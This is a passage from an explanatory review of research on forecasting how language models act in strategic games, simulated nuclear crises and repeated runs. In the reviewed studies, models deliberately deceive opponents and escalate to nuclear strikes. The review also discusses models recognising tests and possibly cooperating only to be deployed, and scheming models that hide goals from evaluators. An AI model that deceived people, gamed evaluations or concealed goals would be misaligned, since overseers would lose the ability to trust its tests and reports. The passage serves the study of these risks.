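3. A statistical model compared the row with decisions by the 13 known agents and with up to 16 earlier games by the agent in question.
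4. It then estimated whether the agent would accept the current offer, or what it would offer next.

Shapira and colleagues scored the acceptance forecasts by AUC, which is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In bargaining, the best version scored 0.67 with no earlier games by the agent and 0.83 with sixteen. In negotiation, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.85. These scores are well above chance, but even at 0.83, the predictor puts about one in six pairs of accepted and rejected offers in the wrong order.

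The predictor's estimates of the next bargaining offer were typically off by $473 on a $10,000 split, compared with $552 without the small language model's internal state. In negotiation, including the internal state made no clear difference because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

Knowing the individual agent helped the predictor more in bargaining than in negotiation. When the researchers removed the marker showing which games came from the agent being predicted, the predictor's score fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in bargaining but hardly changed in negotiation. Removing the offers and other facts about the game cut the negotiation score from 0.83 to 0.62. Much of the predictor's success in negotiation therefore came from information about the game rather than about the particular agent.

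Asking a larger language model to make the prediction worked less well. Given the same sixteen games, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in negotiation. Its R² for bargaining offers was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average offer. These results are for a model observing from outside, not one forecasting its rivals during a simulated crisis.

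The experiment shows that forecasts can carry over to new prompts and control programs, but it did not test whether they carry over to a new generation of models, because all the test agents used one older family. The agents also had no reason to hide their habits from the predictor, whereas a negotiator that knew the other side was forecasting its moves might try to mislead the predictor.

### Choosing a model to play for you

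If we could forecast how models play, we could also choose the right one for each opponent. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, using five games and ten small and medium-sized open-weight (publicly downloadable) models.

Models from the same family sometimes played very differently. In the game of Chicken, each player either dares or swerves, and both do badly if both dare. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of games, while the smaller 3B and larger 30B versions never did. A forecast for the 8B model based on the other two would therefore have been wrong in nearly every game.

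Mammadli and colleagues also measured how many runs it takes to rank the models reliably. They ran each matchup 300 times and checked how often a smaller sample put two models in the same order as the full set. To match the order for 95 percent of pairs, they needed 20 runs in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but 200 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget between several battlefields. About five runs are often enough to stabilise results on ordinary question-and-answer tests.

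Nearly all the models spread their budgets evenly in Blotto, so their moves were easy to forecast. The number for Blotto is high because the models' scores were so similar that small random differences could change the ranking. Forecasting moves can therefore sometimes take far fewer runs than finding out which model is better.

The researchers then let several selection programs choose a model in each of 300 rounds against an opponent they couldn't identify. The best program, a Thompson sampler, kept a running estimate of each model's results and usually chose the one that looked best, but sometimes tried others. In the production game, it scored 48 out of 100 on a combined measure of payoff and cost. Always using Llama 3.1 8B scored 73, and a selector that knew the opponent and could look up past results against it scored 81. Knowing the opponent therefore helps, but these programs experimented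 too much to benefit from what they learned.

Some of the selection programs gave more weight to recent rounds, which should help against an opponent that changes. But when the selection programs played each other, these versions did worse than the plain Thompson sampler. Giving recent rounds more weight does not seem to be enough to forecast an opponent that is also adapting.

### When a forecast carries over

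A test-based forecast works best when the model version is the same, the new game has similar payoffs and a similar ending, and the forecaster needs to know how often the model will make a move, rather than what it will do on a single turn. Even small differences between the test and the new game can matter. For example, a test with no known last round might never have shown that Gemini 3 Pro defects at the end.

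The 2025 prisoner's dilemma tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros were of this kind, since players knew only the probability that the game would end. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the seven tournaments produced more than 30,000 decisions and showed clear differences between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Affonso's data confirm that such differences exist, but also suggest that a "fingerprint" is specific to a model version rather than common to all of a company's models.

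Earlier findings about language models partly hold for newer ones. In 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 kept retaliating after a single defection. Most of the newer models in Affonso's study are also unforgiving, and even the larger Claude models rarely cooperated right after a defection. Akata and colleagues also found that language models did badly in games that required coordination, which looks less true of newer models. Coordination scores in Affonso's study were fairly high, at 0.62 to 0.85, although they come from a different mix of games and opponents.

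A forecast can also fail when the prompt changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that changing the language of a repeated game sometimes affected play as much as changing the model. When Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt's format influenced whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. A company that tests a model in English with one prompt should therefore test it again before using it in another language or with a different prompt.

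A further problem is that a model may recognise the test. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation was a test or otherwise artificial in 19 percent of its ordinary responses, and in 27 percent when its actions were public. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so the true rates may be higher. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it, but Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that testers have to allow for the possibility. A model that reasons well about other agents can also reason about its testers. If it has to cooperate in the test to be deployed, it has a reason to do so even if it plans to defect later.

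## How well do models predict each other in simulated crises?

In simulated nuclear crises, language models usually predict roughly how far an opponent will escalate, but they have made disastrous forecasts when a deadline changed what the opponent stood to lose. Most of the evidence comes from one study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers and wrote down a forecast before every move. Because the models were competing, each had a reason to mislead its opponent.

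### The simulation

Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One side led State Alpha, which had better technology and more warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. The running score was called territory. A side that led by 5 points won outright, and otherwise the side ahead at the end won.

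On each turn, both models went through the same four steps without seeing what the other was doing:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and gave a level of confidence.
3. **Signal.** It publicly declared what it intended to do.
4. **Action.** It chose what it would really do, which could differ from the signal.

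According to the paper's description of these steps, the opponent saw the signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore mislead the opponent only about later turns.

The models chose from 30 options. They saw only verbal descriptions, but the simulation gave each option a number of points:

| Points | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
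| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one battlefield target to a campaign of several |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a full-scale nuclear strike |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action of 125 points or more, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the model whose action was raised had information showing that the increase was accidental.

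### Forecast errors

The table gives the results for all 21 games. The bias is the opponent's actual action minus the forecast, so a positive number means the model underestimated the opponent's escalation.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

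Payne describes the models as generally accurate, but these numbers are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. All of conventional war fits into 100 points, while a single step near the top can cover 150. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a prediction of a border raid (50 points) would count as exact whether the opponent pulled back to its pre-crisis positions or launched an all-out conventional war.

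The paper also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, so we can't tell how much skill the models showed. Some models faced more predictable opponents than others did. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts come from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 points. If its average error in that game was 20 points, its average error in the other games was about 128.

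The last column probably matters most, because a single turn can decide a game. Claude had the smallest average error but lost four of its six deadline games against the other models.

### Signals and deception

Claude's actions were within 50 points of its signals 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Gemini. When Claude departed from its signal, it usually did more than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 usually did less. Gemini went above and below its signals about equally often.

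Payne argues that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Its signals matched 84 percent of its actions below 200 points, but 70 percent of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced. Some of this pattern would appear without any plan to deceive, because signals and actions at the bottom of the scale can easily match within a 50-point margin, and a group of unusually aggressive actions will include many that went further than announced.

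Claude's written reasoning is better evidence. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, Claude writes that its opponent probably expects restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. The models therefore planned deception at times, at least in writing, but it is less clear how much it helped them.

Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, much like Nixon's "madman theory". The idea may have come from its instructions, which described State Beta's leader as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini used about itself. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because all three models played both roles, and Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy on 29 percent of turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2.

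Accidents made the record of past moves even less reliable. There were 46, across 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none did so explicitly, and opponents read the accidents as deliberate. Models therefore learned about their opponents partly from moves those opponents had not chosen.

### Results with and without a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

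| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Having a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Its average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's barely moved. Claude did worse with a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2 was more aggressive. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one.

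The samples are very small. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would still occur about 6 percent of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results also aren't independent, since half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2.

### A fatal forecast

The most instructive game was between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, with a limit of 20 turns. Both leaders were told that defeat would end their government. GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. On turn 18, for example, it signalled a nuclear threat (350 points) but launched a conventional assault (80 points).

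On turn 19, Gemini noted the "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps", concluded that GPT-5.2 would again avoid nuclear weapons, and predicted all-out conventional war (100 points). GPT-5.2 was behind on territory with almost no time left, and it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725 points), 625 points above the forecast. An accident then raised this to all-out nuclear war (1000 points), and Gemini lost.

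Gemini had read the record correctly, but the record came from turns on which GPT-5.2 could still safely wait. Eighteen restrained turns are good evidence about a nineteenth turn of the same kind, but weak evidence about a turn on which restraint means almost certain defeat. A forecast based on earlier rounds would also miss Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

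There is only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 deliberately set a trap for Gemini, though Payne writes that it "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. GPT-5.2's signal and action on turn 19 were both 725 points, so it announced exactly what it chose to do. The reasons quoted in the paper are about territory and the approaching deadline, not Gemini's expectations.

Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It was close to winning and thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. It noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted only a test explosion (250 points). GPT-5.2 threatened a full-scale strike (850 points) and won.

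A forecaster might have done better by ignoring the record and asking what GPT-5.2 would do when facing defeat. GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 points in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself. Knowing about the deadline would have helped predict whether GPT-5.2 would escalate that far, but not on which turn.

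### The 95 percent figure

Reports of the study often claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) repeats this figure. In Payne's paper, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. It is also the share in which at least one side reached 450 points, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

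The press figure has a basis in the paper, but the category of 450 points or more includes the two threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve firing anything. It may also include actions that reached that level only by accident. The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon could therefore be below 95 percent, though it was clearly high.

The figure is also a share of games, not of actions. The paper counts 28 actions of 450 points or more that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be only 70 of 658, or 11 percent.

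All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once, and that model was Gemini. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950 points, and the accident rule raised both to 1000, the level for all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes still contain the incorrect claim that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

### Do the rules cause the escalation?

The simulation's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A concession usually loses territory immediately, so a player trying to win has little reason to choose one. The models received the result of every turn and could have learned this. This may explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and alarming.

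The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the stories because, as Payne acknowledges, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". The best evidence that deadlines themselves matter comes from a contest over mining rights, where no state's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 to 725 points, compared with 125 to 450 in its games without a deadline. However, this scenario also stressed that the winner would take everything.

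The choice of models also limits the study. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the study appeared, and Gemini 3 Flash is from Google's lighter line. Stronger models might forecast better, or they might be harder to predict.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known end more cleanly. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The ranking of outcomes is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. All games stopped after ten periods at most, but in the basic version the players didn't know this. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet and a Gemini) played 20 games each under each condition:

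| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% |
| Three players, unknown end | 81% |
| Two players, known end | 100% |
| Two players, unknown end, with messages | 43% |

Sonnet never went to war in the basic version but always did when it knew which period would be the last. Since only the players' knowledge changed, the story can't explain the difference. But the attacks came much earlier than in Payne's deadline games. Of the 80 wars in games with a known end, 60 began in the first period and only one in the last. Some models explicitly used backward induction to justify attacking at once. Someone who expected an attack near the deadline, based on Payne's study, would have got the timing wrong.

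The two studies also differed on which models were most aggressive. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was the most warlike, with 96 percent of its games ending in war across the four conditions, and Sonnet was the least, with 33 percent. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude was aggressive. The studies used different versions of at least the OpenAI model, which may explain some of the difference.

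League and Dawson removed Payne's list of options and let AI players describe their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Still, their results suggest that models can start a nuclear war without being given a list of nuclear options.

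Models don't necessarily use nuclear weapons when given the option, either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios. The models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model used nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its responses, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

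Repetition explains part of the gap between this result and Payne's. His games averaged 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in 47 percent of games. To reach 95 percent, the chance would have to be about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap may come from the opponent's moves, the scoring and the deadlines, none of which are present in a single question.

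Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options had constrained the models' choices by repeating some of the questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the nuclear topics tested, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled one of the original options, often with conditions attached, and only one included a nuclear element.

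The country a model advised affected its nuclear threats and nuclear use more than threatening language did. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. An existential threat alone is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 became so much more aggressive in Payne's deadline games.

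Even so, the models answered the same questions differently. Their shares of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against judging any one model by these results, because the benchmark can't show why the models differ.

Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but their choices also changed with the scenario.

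Overall, the evidence suggests that a simulation's design largely determines how much escalation occurs, though models differ in how they respond to that design. A forecast based on one simulation may therefore fail in another, even for the same model. The language of the prompt alone can change the result. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

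A single sentence in the prompt can also change models' answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Every model's rating fell when the prompt began by telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3.

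The sentence also changed which facts most affected the ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models and civilian deaths for the other three. Civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when the sentence was included. An observer who had seen only the announced test might therefore expect a model to avoid a war that would kill many civilians, even though a high chance of success could outweigh those deaths in an ordinary prompt.

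## Does one model behave the same way from run to run?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a sampling temperature of zero. This limits any forecast of its behaviour, because someone who knows the model, the game and the exact prompt still can't foresee how identical runs will differ.

Variation between runs also makes a model's mistakes harder to find in testing. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a tester can find it in a few runs and guard against it, but if the mistakes differ each time, a few runs will reveal only some of them.

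### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate these two kinds of mistake by splitting a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has a squared error of 9, but all of it is variance because the average answer is 10.

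Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Here are two models with very different values:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| **Model B** | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much error the model makes overall. Model B is far more incoherent than model A, although it has less bias, less variance and only a fifth of the total error.

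On a single pass-or-fail task, a model's error incoherence equals its probability of passing. If that probability is p, the model's error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), and dividing the variance by the error gives p. A model that passes 90 percent of the time therefore has an incoherence of 90 percent, and one that always fails has an incoherence of zero. This means a model that is good but not perfect at a task will always look incoherent on it.

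### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured error incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. These were current in the summer of 2025, when the researchers did the work, but newer models have since replaced them. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. They used three kinds of task:

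- multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- SWE-bench, where a model fixes reported software problems and unit tests check its code
- safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned about a question, the more incoherent their errors were. This held for all the models and tasks. Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no single right answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. That variation also rose with reasoning length. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

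The researchers compared attempts at the same question, because longer reasoning usually means a harder question and difficulty might explain the pattern. Attempts longer than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a fact about the questions rather than the models. A model might also reason for longer because it is already unsure. The most direct test is to change the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may think. Larger budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign that a model's answer may change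 on another run, but forcing the model to think less would probably not make its answers more consistent.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

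The researchers also trained small models on an artificial task to see whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it steadily. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that was much steeper in some directions than in others. An ordinary program moved downhill from many starting points, and the models learned to predict its next step. The researchers then had each model take steps on its own, starting each one where the last had ended.

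Errors became more incoherent as the walk went on. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster with model size than variance did, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. However, every training example came from a program with the correct objective, so the experiment provides little evidence about models trained by reward, which could learn a different goal that earns the same reward.

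Variance is easy to reduce when a model can answer the same question several times. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers from model B in the table above would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.003 and its error incoherence from 75 to 23 percent. This doesn't work when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

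### Incoherent errors and hidden goals

The idea behind *The Hot Mess of AI* comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. He had separate groups of people rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein argued that advanced AI might therefore cause harm through something like industrial accidents, rather than by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended. *The Hot Mess of AI* draws a similar conclusion from its experiments.

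The survey is weak support for this, because people can judge an entity incoherent for different reasons. A large company with many, sometimes conflicting goals looks less coherent than a thermostat with one simple goal, but the company is much better at achieving its goals. One reader of the essay suggested asking instead how much a system influences its environment.

Under Sohl-Dickstein's account, a system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that he proposed that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the share of it that the system applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence is five times as effective.

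In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. Under the technical meaning, a model with tiny errors, nearly all of them variance, would count as extremely incoherent even though it could be very good at pursuing a goal, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the paper emphasises the cases where larger models were more incoherent, although most of its experiments showed no change or the opposite.

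One author replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The latest version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues have also softened their blog post, where they now call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding and say only that scale doesn't reliably make errors more coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the paper. On model size, he pointed out that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three settings. But those two are the opinion survey and the artificial walking task. The results are mixed in the third setting, where actual language models answer questions.

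More mistakes don't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error, at least on pass-or-fail tasks. If a task is so hard that the model always fails, the error incoherence is zero. So, at least for these tasks, another commenter was wrong to call the main result trivial on the grounds that harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

Another objection matters especially for strategic reasoning, where the best player often has to randomise and the measure can count this as incoherence. In the earlier matching pennies game with unequal stakes, the matcher should play tails two-thirds of the time and heads one-third. If a scorer marked tails as the right answer, a perfect player would have an error of 1/3 and an error incoherence of 67 percent. The problem disappears if the scorer measures how many points the player's strategy loses compared with equilibrium play, because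 a perfect player loses none. Error incoherence is therefore informative only when the scorer has chosen a sensible target.

The most serious dispute is about deception. RobertM objects that the paper assumes away models that hide a goal of their own and behave well until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want.

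This is right only if the test includes situations in which the model acts on its goal. If a scheming model behaves well in every test, the tests can measure only its unintended mistakes, which may well be inconsistent. RobertM makes a similar point in the discussion. The result also depends on what the scorer compares. If a model protects a secret by telling a different lie each time, a scorer who compares its words would find it inconsistent, but one who checks whether it revealed the secret would find it consistent.

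Error incoherence is therefore useful evidence about how models fail at tasks with known answers, but weak evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal. One commenter sympathetic to the research called the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. Sohl-Dickstein is more optimistic, and expects trends measured in small systems to predict the errors of superintelligent ones better than thought experiments do.

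### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice the text sometimes differs, because computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but they still round. The chips that run language models add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between machines and even between runs on one machine.

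These differences are usually far too small to change a word. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied when they grow. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and found three regions:

- **Constant.** The change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical to the last digit.
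- **Chaotic.** The change survives, but rounding errors control what happens to it. The output may stay the same for many small steps and then suddenly jump.
- **Signal-dominated.** The change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, so the output depends on what actually changed in the input.

For one Llama prompt, the constant region ended at a change of about 0.0000000001. Calculating with more digits moved the boundaries between the regions but did not remove them.

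A jump inside the model matters only if it changes which token has the highest score. This seems uncommon on ordinary prompts, where the top token led the runner-up by an average of 0.5 to 1 logit and the tiny changes hardly affected that lead. To show that the top token can change, Islam and colleagues altered the internal numbers for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then made a grid of even smaller changes around that point. The top token differed between about 16 percent of neighbouring points, in an irregular pattern.

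Near-ties may be rare at any one token, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a model that writes 5,000 tokens would have a 39 percent chance of at least one change, and everything it wrote afterwards would depend on the changed token. This could explain some of the variation between supposedly identical runs, particularly long ones.

Islam and colleagues attribute many failures of multi-agent systems to rounding. They cite earlier reports of failure rates of 23 and 31 percent, but their own experiments all use a single model, so they don't test whether groups of models amplify small differences.

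"Chaotic" is also a loose description here. In these experiments, a change passes once through a fixed number of layers, the model's successive stages of calculation. The experiments can show that the model is extremely sensitive, but not that two runs keep separating over time, as a positive Lyapunov exponent would indicate.

Li, Leng and colleagues' earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), has the same problem. They measured how changes grow between the layers of one 14-billion-parameter model. They call the result a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" because each layer does a different calculation and the number of layers is limited. Their other evidence is that accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when they set the smallest 5 percent of the values in every layer to zero. This damages every layer rather than making a tiny change at the start,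 so it doesn't demonstrate chaos.

### Chaos in chains of thought

A better test for chaos is to follow two runs that start almost identically as the model writes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) did this with a reasoning model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They set the temperature to zero, slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt, and compared the resulting texts and internal states.

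In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs produced the same words at first, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one run produced a different token. From that point, each run was continuing a different text, and the two quickly diverged.

This is evidence of sensitive dependence, but not of steady exponential growth. Jaca and colleagues report that an exponential curve generally fits their data poorly, and that they can't robustly estimate the maximal Lyapunov exponent because text changes in whole tokens rather than by arbitrarily small amounts. They suggest counting the tokens until the first difference instead. Farid's formula for the growth of an early error is therefore probably misleading for a run like this, because the error may have no visible effect for hundreds of tokens and then change the whole text at once.

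The researchers also tested how the difference survives for so long by limiting how far back the model could look:

- When each token could draw only on itself, the runs never separated.
- With a very short window, they separated almost immediately.
- With a medium window, they often stayed together permanently, because the altered prompt dropped out of view before it had changed any words.
- With a long window, they separated after a delay.

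The difference therefore seems to persist because the model can access earlier text. An agent that keeps its original instructions in context throughout a long task may remain sensitive to small differences in them.

The experiment provides little evidence about decisions, though. The example prompts asked for long essays on subjects such as interstellar travel and childhood, which have no single right answer. Two runs can use different words and still reach the same conclusion, and in a game they could reason differently but choose the same move. The changes to the prompt were also artificial, since no real wording would produce exactly those numbers. They were larger than ideal because much smaller changes would have been lost in the model's rounding errors. An overseer would find it more useful to know how often such runs end in different actions, and whether this is more common in larger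 models.

### Consistency in agents

Researchers have begun to measure the consistency of AI agents separately from their accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running each task several times and calculating:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and the average is over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs.

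Suppose one agent always succeeds at 60 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 60 percent chance of success on every task. Both have an accuracy of 60 percent, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.04. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail at any of them.

The score needs many runs to be accurate. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0, but with only five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly.

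A more capable model won't necessarily score better on consistency. If a new version succeeds half the time at a task that the old one always failed, it is more useful but less consistent. The Qwen3 results also give no reason to expect that larger models' errors will always be more consistent. GPT-6 Astra nearly always repeated its answer in card-game positions that called for randomising, but that is weak evidence of how consistent it would be on tasks that take hours.

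*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also measures predictability, which it defines more narrowly than usual as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. A well-calibrated agent, for example, succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks where it claims 80 percent confidence. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. The 60-percent gambler above could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming 60 percent confidence, but this wouldn't help a user decide which of its answers to check. Good scores on both measures would help an overseer choose when to step in, even if the overseer couldn't predict what the agent would do.

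Runs with the same final result can still differ in important ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends also checking whether an agent takes similar steps each time. For example, an agent might fix the same bug in all ten runs but delete a user's files in one of them. The review notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an agent's average failure rate may be a poor measure of the damage it could do.

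## Why can players who learn from each other fail to settle down?

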